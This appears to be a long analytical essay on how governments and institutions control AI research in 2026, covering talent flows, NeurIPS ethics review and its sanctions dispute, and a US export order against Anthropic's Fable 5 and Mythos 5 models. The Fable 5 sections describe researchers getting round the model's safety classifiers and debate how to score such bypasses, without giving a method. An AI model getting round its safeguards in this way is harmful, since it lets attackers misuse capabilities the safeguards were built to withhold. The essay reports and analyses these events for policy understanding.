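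The damage to recruitment could be greater. Damien Ma, who directs the Carnegie Endowment's China centre, told a Singapore newspaper, as quoted by Nusca, that in retaining talent "carrots are more important than sticks". China has had success with incentives. Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent AI scientist, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a generously funded institute in Beijing, when the US government's China Initiative had put many scientists of Chinese origin under suspicion. Alexander Yen, an Oxford doctoral student, cites Zhu in *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, and warns others considering a return that they may lose the freedom to leave again.

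Yen does not want Western governments to copy China, but he suggests they might ask strategically important researchers trained at public expense to accept cooling-off periods, repayment clauses or reporting on their later jobs. A cooling-off period is close to a non-compete, and California courts would probably void one in an employment contract. Repayment clauses seem more practical, although a rich lab could repay the money on a researcher's behalf.

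There is little evidence yet on whether any of these measures has changed where people go. The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, but that count begins eight years before the first reported curbs at DeepSeek and covers migrants from every country. American visa policy and better jobs elsewhere could explain much of the fall. Zeki's figures show that departures from DeepMind rose relative to hiring between 2023 and 2026 despite the non-competes, but they do not show how many more people would have left without those agreements.

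The total number of researchers leaving China could also be misleading. Bloomberg's September report, as summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям зі штучного* (2026), suggested that the policy could force ambitious researchers to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Senior engineers might then stop leaving while more new graduates left before any company or ministry asked for their passports, and the total could stay about the same. Detecting this would require counting moves by career stage before and after 2025.

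## Conferences as gatekeepers

In most sciences a researcher's reputation depends mainly on journal articles, but in AI it depends more on papers at a few annual conferences, which send submissions to expert reviewers and reject most of them. The largest is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS, which began in 1987 and is run by a foundation in California. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) tracked where top AI talent goes using a sample of 675 people whose papers NeurIPS had accepted in 2019, when it took about one submission in five. Employers also recruit at the conference. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was a leading sponsor of the 2025 meeting in San Diego and had a recruiting booth, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics*.

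NeurIPS depends on researchers in turn. Submissions grew from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis written for AI practitioners, reports that the conference used more than 20,000 reviewers to judge them, along with 1,600 area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions. It describes the system as volunteer labour. NeurIPS has twice restricted what it publishes, first because of what papers contained and later because of where their authors worked.

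### Impact statements and ethics review

In 2020 NeurIPS required all authors to add a section on how their work might affect society, for good and ill. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) called this perhaps the most significant change any AI venue had made to its publication process. The requirement was easy to meet, because authors could simply write that their work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", as *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) points out. The same study analysed a sample of the statements and found that they varied in how specific and certain they were. The statements covered subjects including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment.

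NeurIPS also introduced an ethics review that year. Ethics advisers assessed papers that reviewers had flagged and that were technically strong. Only thirteen papers reached the advisers. Four were rejected and seven were accepted on conditions, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). Some authors had to rewrite the impact section, and others had to remove a problematic dataset.

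Sources disagree about whether NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone in 2020. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) says this was not possible until 2021, but the blog Computational Complexity (2021) quotes the organisers as writing that they rejected four papers "because of ethical considerations". The most likely explanation is that NeurIPS had promised not to reject papers merely for a poor impact statement, a promise that did not cover ethical problems with the research itself.

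*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed figures. That year the organisers expanded the review to cover every flagged paper, however weak. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or about 3 per cent. The organisers accepted eight papers on conditions, all of which the authors met, and rejected one because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. Another paper, in a separate track for datasets, was rejected partly on ethical grounds.

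NeurIPS accepted 16 per cent of flagged papers, against 25.6 per cent of all submissions. This is poor evidence of a hidden penalty for flagged papers, because some reviewers had flagged papers they just disliked, for reasons such as badly presented results.

An experiment that year showed that whether a paper was flagged depended heavily on who reviewed it. NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two independent committees. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and reviewers on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced an expected overlap of about half a paper, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. Still, only one committee flagged 39 of the 42 papers that were flagged at all.

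The ethics reviewers were only slightly more consistent. When two of them assessed the same paper, both found no ethical issue about 35 per cent of the time, both found one about 39 per cent of the time, and they disagreed in the remaining quarter of cases. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for the names of datasets that their makers had withdrawn and for work on generating faces or voices, and found several papers that nobody had flagged.

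### What the review can and cannot catch

Ethics reviewers in 2021 mostly dealt with consent, privacy, bias and copyright. They also saw some papers that bear on dangerous capabilities, including tools for generating fake text and voices, and attacks on AI systems already in public use. In some of the attack papers, the authors had not properly warned the system's owner. A reviewer who notices this can help, because the owner may be able to fix the flaw before the conference publishes the paper.

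The form listed seven areas of concern for reviewers, and none of them covered making AI systems more capable in general. Reviewers would probably not have flagged a paper that showed how to cut the cost of training a model by a third, and it might have won a prize.

The rules have become more formal since then but, as far as outsiders can tell, no stricter in practice. Chen, Mackey and Poland report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* that the number of ethics reviewers rose from 105 in 2021 to 396 in 2023. NeurIPS (2026), in its current handbook, requires a checklist covering ethics and social impact but no longer requires a section on broader impacts. It tells reviewers that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should generally reward authors who are frank about possible harm.

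Reviewers and area chairs can still flag a paper that may breach the conference's code of ethics. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper, the authors may reply, and the ordinary reviewers and area chair take the comments into account. The ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can do so in extreme cases, regardless of its scientific merit.

The code bans a few things outright, such as research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Under the code, authors should also release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. But they should supply enough information for others to reproduce their results too, which can include code and model weights. The Partnership on AI had warned venues about this conflict, and the handbook does not specify which duty comes first.

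The review was mild partly by design. Bengio and colleagues wanted it to be "educational, not prohibitive", and NeurIPS (2022) likewise wrote that it was not meant to punish or exclude anyone. Reviewers also had little reason to be harsh, since they were busy volunteers, often unsure what counted as a problem, and many would be submitting papers under the same rules. This kind of review can improve a paper and perhaps make some authors think earlier about misuse, but it stopped at most a handful of papers a year in a field that produces many thousands.

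### Five days in March 2026

The second restriction was much harsher. On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published that year's conference handbook, which had a new passage on US sanctions. The passage stated that the law barred its foundation from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. NeurIPS would therefore not accept their papers. The passage linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions.

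Searching for Huawei or the chipmaker SMIC in the search tool would have returned a match. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) adds the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Accounts differ on whether the tool also covered the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to many more Chinese companies and to some universities. Authors could not easily tell who was banned, and NeurIPS had not defined what it meant to represent a sanctioned institution.

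The China Computer Federation (CCF), an academic society, responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese researchers not to submit papers or serve as reviewers or area chairs. Two senior Tencent researchers turned down roles at the conference, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no link to a listed institution or sanctioned country, also refused to review, calling the policy absurd.

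NeurIPS at first defended the rule as a matter of legal requirements and said it was consulting lawyers, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026). Then the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and redirected the money to other conferences, according to its *Statement* (2026), dated 27 March. It also stopped recognising NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" in applications for its own projects.

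NeurIPS backed down later that day. It said it had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, and apologised (NeurIPS, 2026). Baptista reported for Reuters that the apology came soon after CAST's announcement.

### Two lists with very different effects

The mistake was to treat two of OFAC's lists as if they had the same effect. One is the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDNs. Americans must freeze any assets they hold that belong to a listed company, and may not do business with it, including by providing services. The government often uses this list against terrorists and drug traffickers, but not only against them. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that about 873 Chinese entities are on it.

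Huawei and SMIC are on the other list, which covers companies that the government links to China's military or surveillance industries. Americans may not buy or sell those companies' publicly traded securities, but OFAC's *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions* explains that this ban does not extend to unrelated dealings such as buying or selling goods and services. Nothing in this rule stops an American professor from reviewing an SMIC engineer's paper.

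The corrected rule, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only SDNs and anyone the conference reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. It expressly allows submissions from institutions on OFAC's other lists. (It also places OFAC in the State Department, which is wrong.)

Even the narrower rule may go further than the law requires. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* notes that no court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited service. American sanctions law exempts "informational materials", but the exemption protects finished work more clearly than help in producing it. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that sanctioned people could speak at public conferences under certain conditions, but only on the facts of that case. A foundation with a cautious lawyer will probably keep turning SDNs away until OFAC clarifies whether they can take part in peer review.

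### The IEEE precedent

A similar dispute had arisen in 2019, after the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. The IEEE, the engineers' institute that Joseph Meyer had warned in 1977 about cryptography papers, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. Chinese academics objected strongly, and the CCF protested then too. The IEEE lifted the restriction after Commerce clarified that its export rules did not cover peer review.

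An earlier OFAC decision had also affected the IEEE. In 2004, according to The Transmitter, OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. The reversal let IEEE journals continue reviewing and copy-editing work from Iran, Cuba and elsewhere.

In both earlier disputes, the government settled what the law allowed. In 2026 OFAC did not clarify the law, so the conference's new position rests on the foundation's own reading of it. If OFAC took a stricter view, the foundation might have to exclude more people again, whatever its reviewers wanted.

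### What the boycott could change

Losing Chinese authors would have hurt NeurIPS, although estimates of China's share of its papers vary with the method of counting. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* attributes 12 to 15 per cent of accepted papers to institutions in mainland China, while The Wire China cites an analysis in which China overtook the United States in 2025 and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. These figures are hard to reconcile, but China's share is substantial on either one. Losing reviewers might have been worse. A conference can make up for lost authors by accepting a larger share of the remaining submissions, but when reviewers leave, the others must take on more papers or review less carefully.

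The timing strongly suggests that this pressure mattered. The foundation was still defending its rule the day after the CCF's call, but dropped it within hours of CAST's. Even so, the foundation gave up only restrictions that US law had never imposed. It could do so without legal risk, and the change also satisfied critics outside China. It kept the ban on SDNs, which it believes is compulsory.

The harm continued after the rule was dropped. CAST kept its measures after the apology, though they were narrower than some reports suggested, because the association said it would still recognise the influence of NeurIPS papers that Chinese learned societies had fairly evaluated. But researchers could not be sure how their employers would treat such a paper. One former area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect"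 and harm their careers. CAST and other bodies had also begun asking the organisers of Chinese conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

It is not yet clear how many authors stayed away from the Sydney meeting, which opens on 6 December, but experience at another conference suggests the number may be modest. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence after the CCF downgraded it, but that visa problems kept many of them from attending. Visas and China's own travel controls may do more to separate the two countries' researchers than NeurIPS or its critics have.

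The original rule was a poor way to keep AI capabilities from sanctioned companies. It would have stopped Huawei's researchers from publishing at NeurIPS but not from reading everyone else's papers, so Huawei's competitors would have lost the most knowledge. Sanctioned companies would have lost reviewers' early access to unpublished work and some of the conversations through which practical know-how spreads, but that was a small benefit for such a broad ban.

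### Preprints

Papers are often public before a venue has decided anything about them, which makes it hard for any venue rule to slow the spread of a method. NeurIPS allows authors to post their submissions on preprint servers under their own names. The 2026 deadline was in May and the conference is in December, so a method posted at submission will have been public for about seven months when its author presents it. Ethics reviewers first see a paper partway through that period, after the ordinary reviewers have flagged it. They can ask the author to remove a dataset or to warn a company about a flaw, but some readers may already have the earlier version.

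When NeurIPS rejects a paper, its authors can still make it public on the conference's reviewing site, under their names and marked as rejected, if they choose to within two weeks. They can also submit it to another conference.

A stricter conference could refuse papers already posted as preprints. But authors want to establish quickly that they were first, and many would probably go to a rival venue. Even confidential review would require sending the most dangerous papers to several volunteers. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submissions or use the ideas in them before publication, but it cannot reliably check whether they comply. It also publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so a reviewer's detailed explanation of how a method could be misused could become public.

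Venues have more influence over what researchers choose to work on. A doctoral student who knows that no leading conference will accept a certain kind of paper has good reason to pick another subject, and then there is no preprint to post. CAST applied similar pressure when it reduced the career value of a NeurIPS paper, and some researchers reportedly changed their plans within weeks. The leading AI conferences could do this for a narrow class of dangerous work if they agreed on a definition and all applied it. They would still have almost no influence over methods that companies already keep secret.

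## The 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

A company that keeps a model on its own servers decides who can use it, and conferences have no control over that decision. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public. Two months later the US government used export law to decide who could use the next version.

### Mythos Preview and its partners

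Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic thought AI models could now outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws, and that attackers would soon have similar models.

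On 7 April the company therefore announced a restricted release. It gave access to large firms such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix their own flaws first. It also offered up to $100 million in free use. The programme reached many more defenders than OpenAI's had for GPT-2. It also dealt with software flaws, the area where Shevlane and Dafoe expect defenders to gain most from early knowledge.

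On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that checking, reporting and patching them was the slow part. The company thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such a model. But it wrote that a general release would require safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to obstruct defenders, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. A week later it publicly released a model that depended on such safeguards.

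### Executive Order 14409

Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials sixty days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

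Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The government's access period would come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait considerably longer than 30 days.

The order adds that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new AI models. Trump had dropped an earlier plan for voluntary review, and Lawfare reported the fear that such a system could become licensing in practice. The new clause addressed that fear by stopping officials from claiming that this section gives them a licensing power. It does not remove their powers under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves. The Commerce Department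 already had a licensing power under export law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order never defines a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. The order has no penalty for declining. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, warns that a company that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or to become a trusted partner for other developers' models.

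### From release to recall and back

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block harmful hacking requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably still not reach anything dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. This account comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

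Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told federal officials about the research, including, according to Gizmodo, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter notifies one company that it now needs a licence for named exports. Anthropic could no longer give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether the person was in Beijing or San Francisco, and this included its own foreign employees. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes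 to comply.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. That evening it apologised to customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and called the affair a misunderstanding. Its other models stayed available, presumably including Mythos Preview, so the Glasswing partners probably did not lose all access.

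Anthropic and the government negotiated for the next two weeks. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Commerce Department that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to those organisations' foreign employees, and to its own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This suggests that the government trusted a list of approved users more than the safeguards. As worded, the letter also let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 but not the more protected Fable 5.

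The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of about two and a half weeks. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique reported by Amazon over 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations. Anthropic was still consulting the government about the other partners, at home and abroad, even though the legal controls had ended.

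In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a larger programme with three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply.

### Whether access is an export

Under the deemed export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If a company lets a French engineer in California read controlled designs, it has exported them to France. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

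Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

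The second authority is a poor fit for the order, because the order applied to Canadians and Germans as much as to Russians. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use. Officials normally use is-informed letters much more narrowly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* gives the usual example of a letter telling a chip company that it needs a licence to supply particular customers in China.

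Even if the Commerce Department could control the models, it had to show that Anthropic was exporting them. The department's export bureau had concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. This implies that many legislators thought the bureau lacked it.

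The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to AI. A Fable 5 user types a request and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

The government could answer that customers may extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the runnable form into which a computer converts software's source code. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though an engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably should not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

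The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for making a controlled item. This avoids the problem, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not any kind of answer, and the theory would more easily justify requiring a licence for some conversations than banning the whole service.

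The legal case for the order was stronger for Anthropic's own staff. Some employees work directly with the weights, and the essay accepts that giving a foreign employee the weights is probably a release of technology. But nearly everyone who lost access was an ordinary customer, and the legal case for cutting off customers was much weaker.

### The fundamental research exclusion

The fundamental research exclusion in the export regulations protects university researchers but not a company with a secret model. It adopts the policy of Reagan's 1985 directive, NSDD-189. Technology and software fall outside the regulations if they come from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. The regulations define such research much as the directive did, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions on the results for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor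 may still check a paper for its own confidential information or for inventions it wants to patent, if this delays publication only temporarily.

The exclusion protects most academic AI work. If a university group is developing a cheaper way to train language models and plans to publish it, foreign doctoral students can do the experiments and discuss them with colleagues abroad without anyone needing a licence, even if the method could be useful to a foreign army.

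The exclusion covers what the research produces, but not controlled technology that someone supplies for the research. If the June order was lawful, a professor with access to Mythos 5 could not have let a foreign student use it without a licence, even for a study they meant to publish. Academics who study the most capable models depend on companies for access, so an order like this could stop their work even though they remained free to publish the results.

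Contracts can also remove the protection for fundamental research. If a university gives a company a veto over publication, as OpenAI's partners on GPT-2 did, its research on a controlled model might no longer count as fundamental. Lawyers could argue, though, about whether a safety veto is a proprietary or national security restriction.

Companies can use the exclusion too, but not for any method they decide to keep secret. As the leading labs publish less, the exclusion covers a smaller share of their research, and the government could control more of it.

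A related exception covers published technology and software. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that Anthropic could plausibly have used it because Fable 5 was so widely available. That seems doubtful, since customers could query the model but could not obtain a copy. The exception suits open-weight models much better, because anyone can download them. Export law thus gives the government less power over those models than over models whose makers can still withdraw them.

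### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to stop officials from enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026).

Legion LegalTech said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond what export law allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", the exempt category that had come up in the dispute over NeurIPS.

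Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge decided that question. As in Daniel Bernstein's case over encryption code, the government retreated before a court could issue a binding ruling, so the Commerce Department can still make the same legal claim against another model.

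### What the government and the company argued

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a committee member asked about Jassy's reported warning, Kessler answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the government had made its own assessment of the risks of spreading the model, and pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems. According to Axios, the administration also maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concern. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter.

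There was a better argument for acting quickly than the ones Kessler gave. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous to release. If someone had found a way past all of them, attackers could have used it immediately. An is-informed letter took effect within hours, while a regulation would have taken months to write and come too late.

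In reply, Anthropic distinguished a universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, from a narrow one, which unlocks very little. It said testers had found no universal bypass of Fable 5. Amazon's technique had drawn some help with software flaws from Fable 5, but Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. The company argued that if the government recalled models over findings this minor, no leading developer could release anything.

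Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but the government has not published an assessment that contradicts the results. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards before and after the change and found them extremely strong. The lifting of the controls also fits the company's account. The Commerce Department lifted them after Anthropic blocked one technique, even though the company had said from the beginning that people would find others. Officials would probably not have done so if they believed that any bypass made the model too dangerous.

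The government got more than a new classifier, however. Anthropic also promised it earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, rapid notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to say how much the order added. But regardless of what Amazon had found, an official who wanted more influence over future releases would have reason to consider the order a success.

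The secrecy also made the government's motives harder to judge. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the Just Security analysis notes that some people suspected the administration of singling the company out. The Commerce Department could have addressed that suspicion by publishing its reasons and the standard it would apply to other companies.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting their own standard. Anthropic's proposal scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability. A shared scale would let the two sides judge a bypass by the same criteria, though it would not settle who may order a recall.

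### Vetting employees instead of excluding them

The order revived AI companies' worry that the government would bar foreign researchers from the most advanced models altogether. Officials had considered such a ban earlier in the year but left it out of the June executive order after companies objected. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts this history and proposes a compromise.

In July 2023 roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated in another country, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The article also cites figures from MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI researchers. Of those who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Another figure, that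 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions, looks high given how many NeurIPS papers come from institutions in China.

None of these figures shows how many people a ban would affect. Many researchers born abroad have since become American citizens or permanent residents, so the deemed-export rule does not apply to them, and some Americans studied abroad. The number of foreign persons at the leading labs is not public, but it is probably large enough that losing them would hurt the labs.

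The article recommends technology control plans, which defence contractors and chip companies have used for decades. These plans set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions, and cover physical and computer security, staff screening, training and regular checks. AI labs would have to adapt them because a model can produce controlled information that was never stored in a file. The labs would log employees' prompts and the model's responses, as well as which files employees open.

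The amount of vetting would depend on how much harm an employee's access could cause:

| Employee's access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work with no sensitive access | A check of immigration status and government watch lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of their hacking or weapons abilities | A review of travel, contacts, and business or financial ties abroad |
| Ability to move model weights or disable safeguards | The most rigorous checks, adapted from those for security clearances |

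Under this scheme, nobody would be excluded for nationality alone, and most employees would notice little difference. But the second level could still affect people from China most. A Chinese engineer who visits her parents every year and calls them every week has regular travel and continuing contacts there, even if she has never discussed her work with them. The scheme would be fair to her only if reviewers didn't treat ordinary family contact as a warning sign.

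California law creates another difficulty because an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must generally disclose the nature of the inquiry and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Those disclosures could reveal what a counterintelligence investigator was looking for. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 had already directed security agencies to help AI companies protect advanced models, including by assisting with vetting. The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. The employee would then have little chance to correct a mistake, which California's disclosure rules are meant to allow.

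Some staff would still need licences. Nationals of partner countries can work on certain technology without one, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. The government's policy is to refuse Chinese nationals licences for technology on the separate list of military items, so labs might have to exclude them from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model.

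Vetting would have been a reasonable answer to the part of the June order covering Anthropic's employees. A lab already knows who its staff are and can check them before giving them access. It could not vet hundreds of millions of users, so a similar order against a public model would probably still shut it down for everyone.

### A voluntary framework that looks like licensing

The order affected other companies before officials had finished the voluntary framework. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. In July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

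The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events together amount to licensing, because officials were deciding which models needed review, who could use them early and when the public could have them, though Congress had passed no law authorising this. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also described the system as de facto licensing.

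Kessler's own testimony supports them. When a congressman asked what would make the next lab come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that has just watched a competitor lose its main product for more than two weeks will feel some pressure to comply with a request from those officials.

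The order is, if anything, worse than ordinary licensing, where an applicant can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. In 1999, appeals judges rejected the licensing of encryption code partly because it gave officials unlimited discretion.

The administration presented the finished framework to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August, and they agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, compiled some of its terms from sources and press reports. It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one source said it does not clearly define either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, they must keep it in a secure environment and limit employees'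 access, which would also restrict the lab's internal use of an unreleased model.

According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly leaves open-weight models unrestricted once their makers have released them. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that." The framework may therefore delay the best American models without delaying the Chinese open-weight models that also worry officials.

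Smaller and open-source labs disagree about whether being left out helps them. It could let them release models with less delay than the leaders face. But some fear that customers will come to prefer models that seem to have government approval, and companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model. Only a handful of firms attended the briefing, so smaller labs have to rely on press reports for rules that the largest developers already know. The framework was still unpublished in October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, so a small lab had no official text to check whether its next model was covered.

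## The National Security Agency and AI cryptography research in 2026

In the summer of 2026, while the Commerce Department was deciding who could use Anthropic's released models, AI companies were telling the NSA about results that nobody outside the companies had seen. By the end of November, three of them had reportedly paused part of their research at the agency's request. The NSA had tried to influence cryptographers since the 1970s, but instead of approaching professors and journal editors one at a time, it could now talk to a few companies whose models many of those professors used.

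### What the models found

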